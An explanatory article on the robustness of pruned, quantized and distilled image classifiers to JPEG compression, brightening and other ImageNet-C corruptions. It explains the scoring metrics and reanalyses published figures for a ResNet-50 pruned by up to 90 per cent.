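# Robustness of Compressed and Distilled Image Classifiers to JPEG Compression, Brightness Shifts and Other Common Corruptions

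## How image classifiers are made smaller, and two ways their inputs can go wrong

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and picks one category for it from a fixed list, such as "carrot" or "garbage truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants, the weights, come out of training on labelled photographs. Engineers often shrink a network before they put it into a phone or a camera. They then compare the result with the uncompressed model, the original full-size, full-precision network, and the figure they usually look at is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Clean accuracy can hide a loss. A smaller model may match the uncompressed one on good photographs and fall behind it on photographs that are noisy, blurred, too bright or saved as heavily compressed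 JPEG files. (JPEG compression shrinks the picture; model compression shrinks the network that classifies it.)

For every image the network computes one number per category, the logit. A function named softmax turns the logits u₁, u₂, … into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

The classifier's answer is the category with the highest probability. Training lowers a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct category. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, so compressing the model can shift every logit without reducing clean accuracy. But when the two largest logits are nearly equal, a small shift in them can change the answer, whether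 it comes from altered weights or an altered image.

Small devices have little memory and little power. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) reports that the widely used network ResNet-50 has over 23 million weights and takes up more than 95 megabytes. Moving those weights uses more energy than calculating with them. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on a chip process that was already old, accessing a 32-bit number in off-chip memory takes 640 picojoules, while multiplying two such numbers takes 3.7. At that rate, a network with a billion connections, run 20 times a second, would draw 12.8 watts for memory access alone, far more than a phone can spare. Networks also need to run quickly because slow applications lose users.

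### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, and the share of weights at zero is called the sparsity. At 90 per cent sparsity, only one weight in ten still contributes to the output. Han and colleagues train the network, delete every weight whose magnitude falls below a threshold, then retrain the remaining weights to compensate. They can repeat this cycle, pruning a little more each time. With a threshold of 0.05, the four weights 0.8, −0.03, 0.4 and 0.01 become 0.8, 0, 0.4 and 0, a sparsity of 50 per cent. In practice, the weights are multiplied by a mask of ones and zeros, which stays fixed during retraining so that deleted weights remain at zero. Other methods score a weight by how much the loss would change without it, and some prune before or during training.

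How much a device gains from pruning depends on where the zeros fall. Unstructured pruning can remove any individual weight, so the zeros are scattered irregularly. The file can shrink if it stores only the remaining weights and their positions, but an ordinary processor still multiplies by the zeros, so the network runs no faster without special software or hardware. Structured pruning removes entire filters or layers. A filter is a small grid of weights that slides across the image and responds to one pattern. The remaining network is smaller but keeps a regular shape, so it runs faster on any machine. Structured pruning is less selective, though, because removing a filter also removes any useful weights in it.

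Cheng and colleagues also describe a compromise, semi-structured pruning, in which the zeros follow a fixed pattern. In the 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero, as in the example above. Some NVIDIA graphics processors have circuits that exploit this pattern.

### Quantization

Quantization keeps the weights but stores each with fewer bits; the number of bits is called the bit width. Networks usually train with 32-bit floating-point numbers, while a quantized network might use 8-bit integers, which allow 256 different values. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts memory to a quarter, which would bring ResNet-50 down to about 24 megabytes. It also reduces the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021). The reduction in computation requires low precision not only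 in the weights but also in the activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Quantizing the weights alone mostly saves storage.

The standard scheme maps a real number r to an integer q and back again with two constants, a scale s and a zero point z. For a bit width of b:

q = clamp(round(r / s) + z, 0, 2ᵇ − 1)

r̂ = s · (q − z)

The scale is the distance between neighbouring values on the grid. The zero point is the integer that stands for a real zero. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) requires it to represent zero exactly, because networks often pad the borders of their arrays with zeros. The clamp replaces any value outside the grid's range with the nearest value on the grid.

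Suppose that b is 8, s is 0.01 and z is 128. A weight of 0.347 becomes round(34.7) + 128 = 163, which converts back to 0.01 × (163 − 128) = 0.35, a rounding error of 0.003. A weight of 1.5 would map to 278, but the clamp reduces this to 255, which represents 1.27, so the clipping error is 0.23. A larger scale would reduce the clipping but make the rounding coarser. This trade-off is much worse with fewer bits. For example, 4 bits give only 16 values, which must be 0.17 apart to cover the same range from −1.28 to 1.27.

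Post-training quantization applies the mapping to a finished network, with little or no further data. It works poorly when weights of very different sizes share one scale, because a single outlier stretches the grid and leaves the small weights with few distinct values. Quantization-aware training accounts for rounding error during training. In Jacob and colleagues' method, the network rounds its weights and activations on every forward pass, as the device later will, while the training program makes small updates to a full-precision copy of the weights. The network thus learns weights that still work after rounding. This method requires labelled data and more computing time, and it helps mostly at low bit widths.

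### Knowledge distillation

In knowledge distillation one network, the student, trains to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. A label carries only the name of the right category, whereas the teacher's probabilities also rank the wrong ones. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a BMW, which a good classifier will rarely mistake for a garbage truck but will mistake for a carrot far more rarely still. Those small probabilities record how the teacher generalizes. They are so close to zero, however, that they barely affect the loss, and so Hinton and colleagues divide all logits by a temperature T before the softmax:

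pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 flattens the distribution, which raises the small probabilities. The teacher and student use the same T during training, and the trained student then uses T = 1.

The usual measure of the gap between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ), which is zero when the two agree. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the whole loss in its common form:

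loss = (1 − α) · (cross-entropy with the label, at T = 1) + α · T² · KL(p‖q)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the teacher gets relative to the label. Hinton and colleagues used the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities, while later papers use the divergence. The two differ by an amount that does not depend on the student, so they give identical gradients.

Take a photograph of a car and three categories, with T = 3.

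| Category | Teacher's logit | Student's logit | Teacher, T = 1 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 3 | Student, T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 6 | 3 | 0.950 | 0.909 | 0.665 | 0.576 |
| Truck | 3 | 0 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.245 | 0.212 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.090 | 0.212 |

The student already predicts the right class, and its cross-entropy with the label is only −ln 0.909 = 0.095, but it gives truck and carrot the same probability. The divergence at T = 3 is 0.665 ln(0.665/0.576) + 0.245 ln(0.245/0.212) + 0.090 ln(0.090/0.212), about 0.054, and multiplying by T² = 9 gives 0.484. With α at 0.9, the total loss is 0.1 × 0.095 + 0.9 × 0.484, or 0.445, nearly all of it from the teacher's term.

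The gradients of the label loss and the teacher's term differ in direction as well as in size. The slope of the label loss is 0.045 for both the truck logit and the carrot logit, so training on the label alone pushes both down equally. The slopes of the teacher's term, including its factor of T² = 9, are −0.098 for truck and +0.366 for carrot, so training on it raises the truck logit and lowers the carrot logit. The factor T² is needed because the raw gradient of the soft term is (q − p)/T, and at high temperatures q − p also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T. Without the correction, raising the temperature would weaken the teacher's influence.

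Distillation can also use the networks' hidden layers. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) describes feature-based methods, which guide the student at these layers by aligning its intermediate representations with the teacher's.

Distillation does not require a small student. Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018), in *Born-Again Neural Networks*, gave their students the same architecture and number of weights as the teachers because they wanted to study the training method apart from compression. A model can also be made smaller without a teacher. Han and colleagues prune and retrain the network, and post-training quantization may involve no training at all. An experiment that distils a small student from a large teacher therefore changes both the size of the network and the signal it learns from. To separate their effects, an experimenter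 also needs a network of the student's size trained on the labels alone.

### Common corruptions and adversarial alterations

A common corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur, fog, brightening or JPEG compression, made without reference to the model being tested. The experimenter chooses the corruptions in advance, often at several severities, and tests every model on the same kinds. To make an adversarial alteration, a program searches for a small change to the image that causes a particular model to fail.

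*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced the standard corruption benchmark ImageNet-C, formally defines both corruption robustness and adversarial robustness. Let f be the classifier, x an image and y its correct category. Corruption robustness is the probability that f(c(x)) = y, averaged over a set of corruptions c. Adversarial robustness is the lowest probability that f(x + δ) = y over all alterations δ within a small size limit. In practice, attack tests search for a separate δ that makes the classifier mislabel each image, and they count an image as correct only if the search fails.

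The budget can be defined in several ways. The most common is the L-infinity limit, under which no colour value of any pixel may change by more than ε. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each value move up or down by at most four levels. Other definitions limit the sum of the absolute changes (L1) or their Euclidean length (L2). Common corruptions are not bound by such limits. Brightening a photograph by 50 levels exceeds a four-level limit on nearly every pixel but leaves the subject easily recognizable.

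The harm from such small changes is easiest to understand in a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that if every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects all add up. With 10,000 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, the output shifts by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If the signs are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.01, a hundred times smaller. Good accuracy under random noise is therefore weak evidence that a model can withstand attacks. Likewise, a model that withstands adversarial changes of four levels may still fail on fog.

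Goodfellow and colleagues turned this argument into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, once, and moves every colour value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* also proposed training on such images, which developed into what is now called adversarial training. FGSM takes little compute but is a rather weak test. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was designed for speed, not to find the most damaging alteration. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can miss a failure that several short steps would find.

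Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes short steps. After each step, it brings any colour value that differs from the original by more than ε back within that limit, then computes a new gradient. The attack's strength depends on the number and size of the steps, and choosing them poorly makes a model look more robust than it is.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which removes that choice. It combines FAB, Square Attack and two versions of PGD that set their own step size. Square Attack uses random search and needs only the model's output scores, so it is useful when gradients are misleading, as they can be in a network with many rounding steps. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. For example, if two attacks each leave 50 of 100 images correctly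 classified, but only 35 are correct under both, the score is 35.

*RobustMQ* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses all three tests, in order of increasing strength and computation, and gives the attacker full access to the model's structure and gradients. Even the strongest test can show only that a model is vulnerable on a given image, because when an attack finds no harmful alteration, a better search might still find one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on adversarial robustness, and comparing a compressed model with an uncompressed one is of little use unless both are tested with the same attack at the same ε. Proving that no harmful alteration exists within the limit is a separate problem, called formal verification. Melis and colleagues note that solving it exactly is NP-hard, which in practice means that computing time can grow exponentially with network size.

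## How accuracy loss under JPEG compression and brightness shifts is measured

Researchers measure corruption robustness by counting how many altered photographs a model classifies correctly. Many studies use ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published, or the smaller CIFAR sets that they made in the same way. Researchers can turn these counts into a score in several ways, so they can start from the same counts and reach different conclusions about which model is more robust.

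### ImageNet-C and its CIFAR versions

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers usually test on its validation set, which holds 50,000 images. Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to these images at five severities, which gives 75 altered versions of each one.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
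| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Brightness is in the weather group because it varies with daylight. Some corruptions are partly random (each image gets its own fog, for instance), but JPEG compression and brightness shifts are deterministic.

Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to state it clearly if they do. If a network was trained on heavily compressed photographs, a high score on such photographs does not show that it can handle unfamiliar corruptions. They provide four extra corruptions for researchers to use while adjusting a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

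CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same idea to images of 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 or 100 categories. In the published data, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the file for each corruption contains the same 10,000 test images at each severity, in order from 1 to 5. With 10,000 images, an accuracy near 60 per cent has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a gap of a few tenths of a point between two models at a single severity is weak evidence that one is more accurate.

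### What JPEG compression removes

The program produces the JPEG corruption by saving the image as a JPEG file at a low quality setting and reopening it. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) lists the encoder's steps as colour conversion, a discrete cosine transform, quantization and Huffman coding. Most of the damage happens during quantization, which rounds numbers much as weight quantization does but applies to the image rather than the network.

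Colour conversion turns the red, green and blue values into one lightness channel and two colour channels. Many encoders then halve the width and height of the colour channels, a setting known as 4:2:0, because people see fine colour detail poorly. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026), a study of tracing generated images to their source, uses 4:2:0 in all its JPEG tests.

Next the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites every block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. The cosine transform computes how strongly each pattern is present. For pixel values p(x, y), with x, y, u and v all running from 0 to 7, a JPEG module hosted on Hugging Face uses the usual formula:

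F(u, v) = ¼ · a(u) · a(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ (p(x, y) − 128) · cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) · cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here a(0) is 1/√2 and every other a is 1. The coefficient F(0, 0) depends only on the average of the block. Higher values of u and v correspond to finer waves, and at u = 7 the wave changes sign at nearly every pixel. Nothing in the block has been lost yet, because the inverse transform would recover the 64 pixels from the 64 coefficients.

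The encoder then divides each coefficient by an entry T(u, v) in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies by the same entry:

F̂(u, v) = T(u, v) · round(F(u, v) / T(u, v))

Any coefficient smaller than half its table entry becomes zero. The tables generally have larger entries for finer waves, and a lower quality setting makes all the entries larger. The last step, Huffman coding, loses no information. It gives the most common numbers the shortest codes, so having many zeros makes the file smaller.

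A block of faint vertical stripes whose columns alternate between 140 and 132 has an average of 136, which gives F(0, 0) = 64. The stripes give 29.0 for the finest horizontal wave and 10.2, 6.8 and 5.8 for three coarser ones; all other coefficients are zero. In a simplified table with 16 for the average and 30 for every wave, 64/16 is 4, 29.0/30 rounds to 1, and the three small coefficients round to 0. The decoder restores 64 and 30, so the stripes survive with uneven contrast. If every entry in the table is doubled, F(0, 0) is still restored to 64, but 29.0/60 rounds to 0, so all 64 pixels become 136 and the stripes disappear.

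At low quality settings, JPEG compression removes faint, fine variation, which flattens textures such as fur, fabric and foliage that consist largely of it. Compression also adds artifacts. The encoder rounds each block separately, so two neighbouring blocks of a smooth sky can end up with different averages and a visible edge between them. The loss of high-frequency components also leaves ripples around strong outlines. A classifier that relies on texture therefore loses some of its evidence and receives false edges in its input.

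The effect of JPEG compression also depends on image size. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 28 by 28 JPEG blocks, while a CIFAR image has only 4 by 4. *RGB no more* (2022) uses the 28 by 28 grid to train networks directly on JPEG coefficients. Flattening a single block can erase the detail of an animal's head in a CIFAR image, but may affect only a patch of grass in an ImageNet photograph.

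### What the brightness corruption does

The brightness corruption works on colours written as hue, saturation and value (HSV). Value is the largest of a pixel's red, green and blue levels on a scale from 0 to 1. The program converts the image to HSV, adds a constant c to every pixel's value, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and converts back:

V′ = min(V + c, 1)

*Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same procedure and uses a single c of 0.5.

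Hue and saturation stay fixed, so red, green and blue all grow by the factor V′/V. An orange pixel with levels (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) has a value of 0.8. Adding 0.1 turns it into (0.9, 0.45, 0.225). Adding 0.3 or 0.5 would raise its value to 1.1 or 1.3, which the program clips to 1, so the pixel becomes (1, 0.5, 0.25) in both cases.

Clipping destroys information. With c at 0.5, every pixel that started at a value of 0.5 or more ends at 1, so greys of 0.6 and 0.9 both turn white and the edge between them disappears. In dark areas, black becomes mid-grey, and a nearly black pixel with a slight tint, such as (0.02, 0.01, 0), becomes (0.52, 0.26, 0), a strong brown, so faint colour noise in the shadows grows 26-fold in this case.

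In other test suites, "brightness" refers to different operations. *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* multiplies brightness by 1.2, 1.6 or 2.0, which leaves black pixels black. *Refine-IQA* (2025), a paper on judging image quality, also darkens images, using offsets from −0.1 to −0.5.

### The settings at each severity

The settings below come from yamle, a Python library whose corruption functions adapt the code of Hendrycks and Dietterich. The listed changes to that code involve image size, motion blur and the omission of an attack method. JPEG quality runs up to 100, and lower numbers mean stronger compression.

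| Severity | JPEG quality, ImageNet-C | JPEG quality, CIFAR-C | Brightness offset, ImageNet-C | Brightness offset, CIFAR-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 80 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 18 | 65 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 58 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 7 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The brightness test only brightens images, because all ten of its offsets are positive. A good score on it is therefore no evidence that a model can handle underexposed photographs.

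The two benchmarks also use different JPEG settings for the same severity level. The harshest setting for CIFAR, quality 40, is milder than the gentlest one for ImageNet, quality 25. Quality 40 may still do serious harm to CIFAR images because they are so small, but accuracy losses at the same severity level are not directly comparable between the benchmarks.

The ImageNet-C settings cover the range in which earlier work had found substantial accuracy loss. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports that the accuracy of the networks it tested hardly fell between JPEG quality 100 and 20, so its main experiments used qualities from 20 down to 2. By that measure, only severities 2 to 5 should reduce accuracy much, though a compressed network could start losing accuracy at a higher JPEG quality than the networks tested in 2016.

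Other suites define severity levels differently. *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether models can name the distortion in an image, uses JPEG qualities of 43, 36, 24, 7 and 4. Most of its levels come from an older collection whose makers adjusted them by hand until visual quality fell in roughly equal steps, then checked them with crowdsourced ratings. In some suites, changing the severity level makes little difference. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured how much each level changes an image and found that the five levels of a distortion named "Jitter" are practically identical.

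### From counts to scores

Take one corruption. Let A₀ be a model's clean accuracy and A(s) its accuracy at severity s. The matching error rates are E₀ = 1 − A₀ and E(s) = 1 − A(s), and a reference model has error rates R₀ and R(s). The common scores are then:

accuracy under corruption: Ā = (1/5) · Σₛ A(s)

drop in points: A₀ − Ā

relative drop: (A₀ − Ā) / A₀

corruption error: CE = 100 · Σₛ E(s) / Σₛ R(s)

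relative corruption error: 100 · Σₛ (E(s) − E₀) / Σₛ (R(s) − R₀)

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced both forms of corruption error, using the 2012 network AlexNet as the reference. They divide by AlexNet's errors because some corruptions are harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5 per cent of brightened images, 60.7 per cent of JPEG-compressed images and 92.3 per cent of images with impulse noise. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average corruption error over the 15 corruptions, and the relative mCE is the average relative corruption error. Lower is better for both.

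The scores can contradict one another. The following numbers are invented, and the accuracy under JPEG stands for the average over the five severities.

| | Model A | Model B | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| Accuracy under JPEG | 60% | 56% | 40% |
| Drop in points | 20 | 14 | 16 |
| Relative drop | 25% | 20% | 28.6% |
| Corruption error | 66.7 | 73.3 | 100 |
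| Relative corruption error | 125 | 87.5 | 100 |

Model A is right more often than Model B on compressed photographs, so it scores better on accuracy and on corruption error, where dividing its 40 per cent error by the reference model's 60 per cent gives 66.7. Model B scores better on every measure of decline, and keeps 80 per cent of its clean accuracy compared with A's 75 per cent. A is the better choice for classifying a stream of compressed photographs, while the measures of decline show how much compression harms each model.

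Measures of accuracy loss can rank the same models differently. Model A has a smaller relative drop in accuracy than the reference model (25 against 28.6 per cent) but a larger drop in percentage points (20 against 16). Relative corruption error is a ratio of drops in percentage points, so it rates A as less robust than the reference.

The measures also conflict on real networks. For JPEG, Hendrycks and Dietterich give ResNet-50 a corruption error of 77, clearly better than AlexNet's 100, but a relative corruption error of 132, clearly worse than AlexNet's 100. Their figures imply that ResNet-50 falls from 76.1 per cent accuracy to about 53, and AlexNet from 56.5 to 39.3. Each loses about 30 per cent of its clean accuracy, so the two are level by relative drop. For brightness, ResNet-50 is better than AlexNet on both measures, with a corruption error of 57 and a relative corruption error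 of 62.

When two models have the same clean accuracy, every score ranks them the same way on a single corruption, because the scores then depend only on accuracy under that corruption. Comparisons at nearly equal clean accuracy are therefore the most informative for compressed models. SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small, makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images (41.8 per cent against 43.5). Its corruption error for JPEG is 134, meaning it misclassifies about 81 per cent of the JPEG images, 20 points more than AlexNet. Its mCE of 104.4 barely reflects this gap, because the two networks are close on most other corruptions.

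Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested two versions of CondenseNet, a network made small partly by pruning. The less pruned version has a clean error of 26.3 per cent and an mCE of 80.8, while the more heavily pruned one has a clean error of 28.9 per cent and an mCE of 84.6. DenseNet-121, a larger network, has a clean error of 25.6 per cent and an mCE of 73.4. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that being small does not make a network robust. The comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning, because neither CondenseNet is a pruned copy of DenseNet-121.

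The mCE and relative mCE average over 15 corruptions but give them unequal weight. In the mCE, an extra percentage point of error on brightened images adds 1.6 times as much as one on images with impulse noise, because AlexNet's error is lower on brightened images. In the relative mCE the factor is 3.75, because AlexNet loses only 13.0 points to brightness and 48.8 to impulse noise. JPEG compression also has a large weight, since AlexNet loses only 17.2 points to it. A modest loss on these two mild corruptions can therefore raise a model's relative mCE considerably.

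Averages can also hide accuracy changes in opposite directions under different corruptions, so anyone interested in JPEG compression and brightness needs separate figures for each. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained an InceptionV3 classifier on images with added Gaussian noise. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose from 56.2 to 63.6 per cent under JPEG compression, stayed about the same under brightness shifts (68.6 and 68.8), and fell from 60.0 to 54.0 under fog.

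### Three quantities with the name mCE

Papers on compressed models use "mCE" for three different measures. Some follow the original definition and divide the model's errors by AlexNet's. Others divide by the uncompressed model's errors, so the uncompressed model scores 100 and a higher value means that the compressed model makes more mistakes. Still others report the average error without dividing it by a baseline.

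Suppose model B in the table above is a compressed copy of model A. Its error under JPEG is 44 per cent, compared with 40 for A and 60 for the reference. B's corruption error is then 73.3 by the first definition, 110 by the second and 44 by the third. A reader who mistook the 44 for an AlexNet-based score would think B exceptionally robust. The definitions can also rank models differently over several corruptions, because each weights the corruptions differently.

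### Why accuracy levels from different papers rarely compare

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEG files. Every image in the set therefore has some JPEG damage, and the images for the JPEG corruption were compressed twice. The CIFAR versions are stored as arrays of pixel values, so saving them added no compression. Some researchers apply the corruptions themselves, in memory, just before the image enters the network, instead of using the ImageNet-C files.

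The difference can be enormous. Ford and colleagues tested their noise-trained InceptionV3 on Gaussian noise at severity 5, where it classified 57 per cent of the images correctly in memory and 10 per cent from the released files. People can hardly see any difference between the two kinds of image. Averaged over all five severities, the accuracies under Gaussian noise were:

| Training | Noise applied in memory | Released JPEG files |
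|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With added Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

Training on noise brings a gain of 27.2 points when images are corrupted in memory, but only 3.7 when the corrupted images are saved to disk as JPEGs. The network had probably learned to cope with pure Gaussian noise, and the JPEG encoder alters that noise. The pipeline therefore changes both the scores and how much a method seems to help. For this reason, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the in-memory and on-disk versions of a corruption as separate tests.

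The benchmark's instructions, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)*, strongly recommend using the stored files so that everyone tests on identical images. Even so, two JPEG decoders can turn the same file into slightly different pixels. The order of resizing and corruption also matters, because shrinking a corrupted image averages neighbouring pixels and removes part of the noise. The functions in PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*, a public software package, take an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so the user has to shrink the photograph before corrupting it. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library from Google, offers its own regenerated copy of the benchmark, and the version notes record a correction to the order of cropping and resizing and to the file encoding. Results from before and after that correction may differ for the same network.

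Some papers also leave out part of the test. *SwordBench* (2026), which studies ways of steering a model's internal representations, drops severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Averaging over the remaining four levels will normally give a better result than averaging over all five.

The instructions give an example of how such differences affect a claimed improvement. The ResNet-50 baseline in their ranking has an mCE of 76.7, but a paper by Lopes and colleagues reports 80.6 for its own ResNet-50 baseline. The paper's method reaches 74.3, an improvement of 6.3 over its own baseline but only 2.4 over the one in the ranking.

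## A ResNet-50 pruned by up to 90 per cent

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019, revised 2021), Hooker, Courville and colleagues pruned ResNet-50 to several sparsities and tested the resulting models on ImageNet-C. The paper lists accuracy separately for each corruption, so a reader can work out how much of the accuracy lost to pruning under JPEG compression or brightening is also lost on clean photographs.

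### Pruning during training

Hooker and colleagues pruned each network while training it from random weights. As the network learned, they set more and more of its smallest weights to zero until it reached a target sparsity, such as 70 or 90 per cent. A zeroed weight still received gradient updates, so it could come back if it had been removed by mistake. They chose the pruning schedule with a small search for the best clean accuracy, without considering corruption robustness.

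The researchers trained 30 networks at each sparsity, each from a new random start, and 30 uncompressed networks for comparison. Even two networks trained the same way classify many images differently, so comparing one pruned network with one uncompressed network would not show which differences come from pruning.

The uncompressed networks are also a fair control because they were trained for the same number of steps. In studies that prune a finished network and then retrain it, the pruned network has also had more training than the original. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found that retraining alone changed several measures of a network's inner workings about as much as pruning did.

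### Clean loss and extra loss

At 90 per cent sparsity clean accuracy falls from 76.68 to 72.60 per cent, a loss of 4.08 points. A network that has become slightly worse at recognizing objects will be worse on JPEG-compressed photographs too, even if it copes with compression exactly as well as before. To find the part of the loss that belongs to the corruption, subtract the clean loss:

extra loss = (U_c − P_c) − (U₀ − P₀)

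U is the accuracy of the uncompressed network and P is the accuracy of the pruned one. The subscript c means accuracy on a corruption, averaged over the five severities, and 0 means accuracy on clean images. For JPEG compression at 90 per cent sparsity, the result is (65.75 − 60.57) − 4.08 = 1.10 points. The accuracies below come from Hooker and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them by subtraction.

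| Test images | 0% sparsity | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | Loss at 90% | Extra loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.68 | 75.02 | 72.60 | 4.08 | – |
| Brightness | 69.49 | 67.50 | 64.12 | 5.37 | 1.29 |
| JPEG compression | 65.75 | 63.47 | 60.57 | 5.18 | 1.10 |
| Pixelation | 57.34 | 54.93 | 51.31 | 6.03 | 1.95 |
| Elastic transformation | 57.09 | 55.09 | 52.81 | 4.28 | 0.20 |
| Fog | 56.21 | 54.46 | 50.36 | 5.85 | 1.77 |
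| Defocus blur | 49.77 | 47.49 | 44.69 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Contrast | 42.30 | 41.34 | 38.04 | 4.26 | 0.18 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 40.89 | 38.75 | 36.87 | 4.02 | −0.06 |
| Zoom blur | 37.16 | 34.60 | 31.78 | 5.38 | 1.30 |
| Gaussian noise | 45.43 | 42.01 | 32.88 | 12.55 | 8.47 |
| Shot noise | 43.82 | 39.88 | 30.80 | 13.02 | 8.94 |
| Impulse noise | 42.23 | 37.91 | 25.29 | 16.94 | 12.86 |

Most of the loss under JPEG compression and brightening therefore already appears on clean images. But under impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, the pruned network loses four times as much as it does on clean images. At 70 per cent sparsity the pattern is similar but much weaker, with an extra loss of 0.33 points for brightness, 0.62 for JPEG and 2.66 for impulse noise.

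The average over the 12 corruptions hides this split. Mean accuracy falls from 50.6 to 43.3 per cent, an extra loss of 3.25 points, but the extra loss is below 2 points for nine of the corruptions and above 8 for the three kinds of noise. Those three account for 30 of the 39 points of total extra loss. An engineer who relied on the average would overestimate the extra loss from JPEG compression about threefold and expect only about a quarter of the true extra loss from impulse noise.

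The difficulty of noisy images does not alone explain the noise results. The uncompressed network does about as badly on frosted-glass blur, zoom blur and low contrast as on noise, with accuracies between 37 and 42 per cent, but pruning causes at most 1.3 points of extra loss on any of these three corruptions.

Pruning causes little extra loss under JPEG compression and brightening, and how that loss compares with the loss on clean images depends on the scale. Hooker and colleagues divide each change in accuracy by the uncompressed network's accuracy on the same images, unlike the relative drop defined earlier, which compares a model with its own clean accuracy. On their scale, the pruned network loses 7.7 per cent under brightening and 7.9 per cent under JPEG compression, against 5.3 per cent on clean images, so pruning does more damage under both corruptions. But pruning multiplies the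 number of errors by 1.17 on clean images, 1.18 on brightened ones and 1.15 on JPEG images, so by this measure it does slightly less damage under JPEG compression than on clean images. Under impulse noise the factor is 1.29, and the extra damage is serious on every scale.

### Discrepancies in the published figures

The main text of the paper doesn't match its table in several places. Hooker and colleagues attribute the largest relative fall at 90 per cent sparsity, 40.11 per cent, to shot noise, but the table has 29.71 for shot noise and 40.12 for impulse noise, so the text probably names the wrong corruption. They also describe brightness as the mildest case, although elastic transformation has a slightly smaller fall in the table (7.50 against 7.74 per cent). They mention 16 corruptions, but the table lists 12 and leaves out motion blur, snow and frost.

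The number of networks behind each accuracy is also uncertain. The table's caption mentions 50 trained models, but according to the appendix the robustness results average over five. The table gives no measure of spread, and five training runs could differ by a few tenths of a point by chance, so the uncertainty matters for extra losses of about one point but hardly for a loss of 12.9 points.

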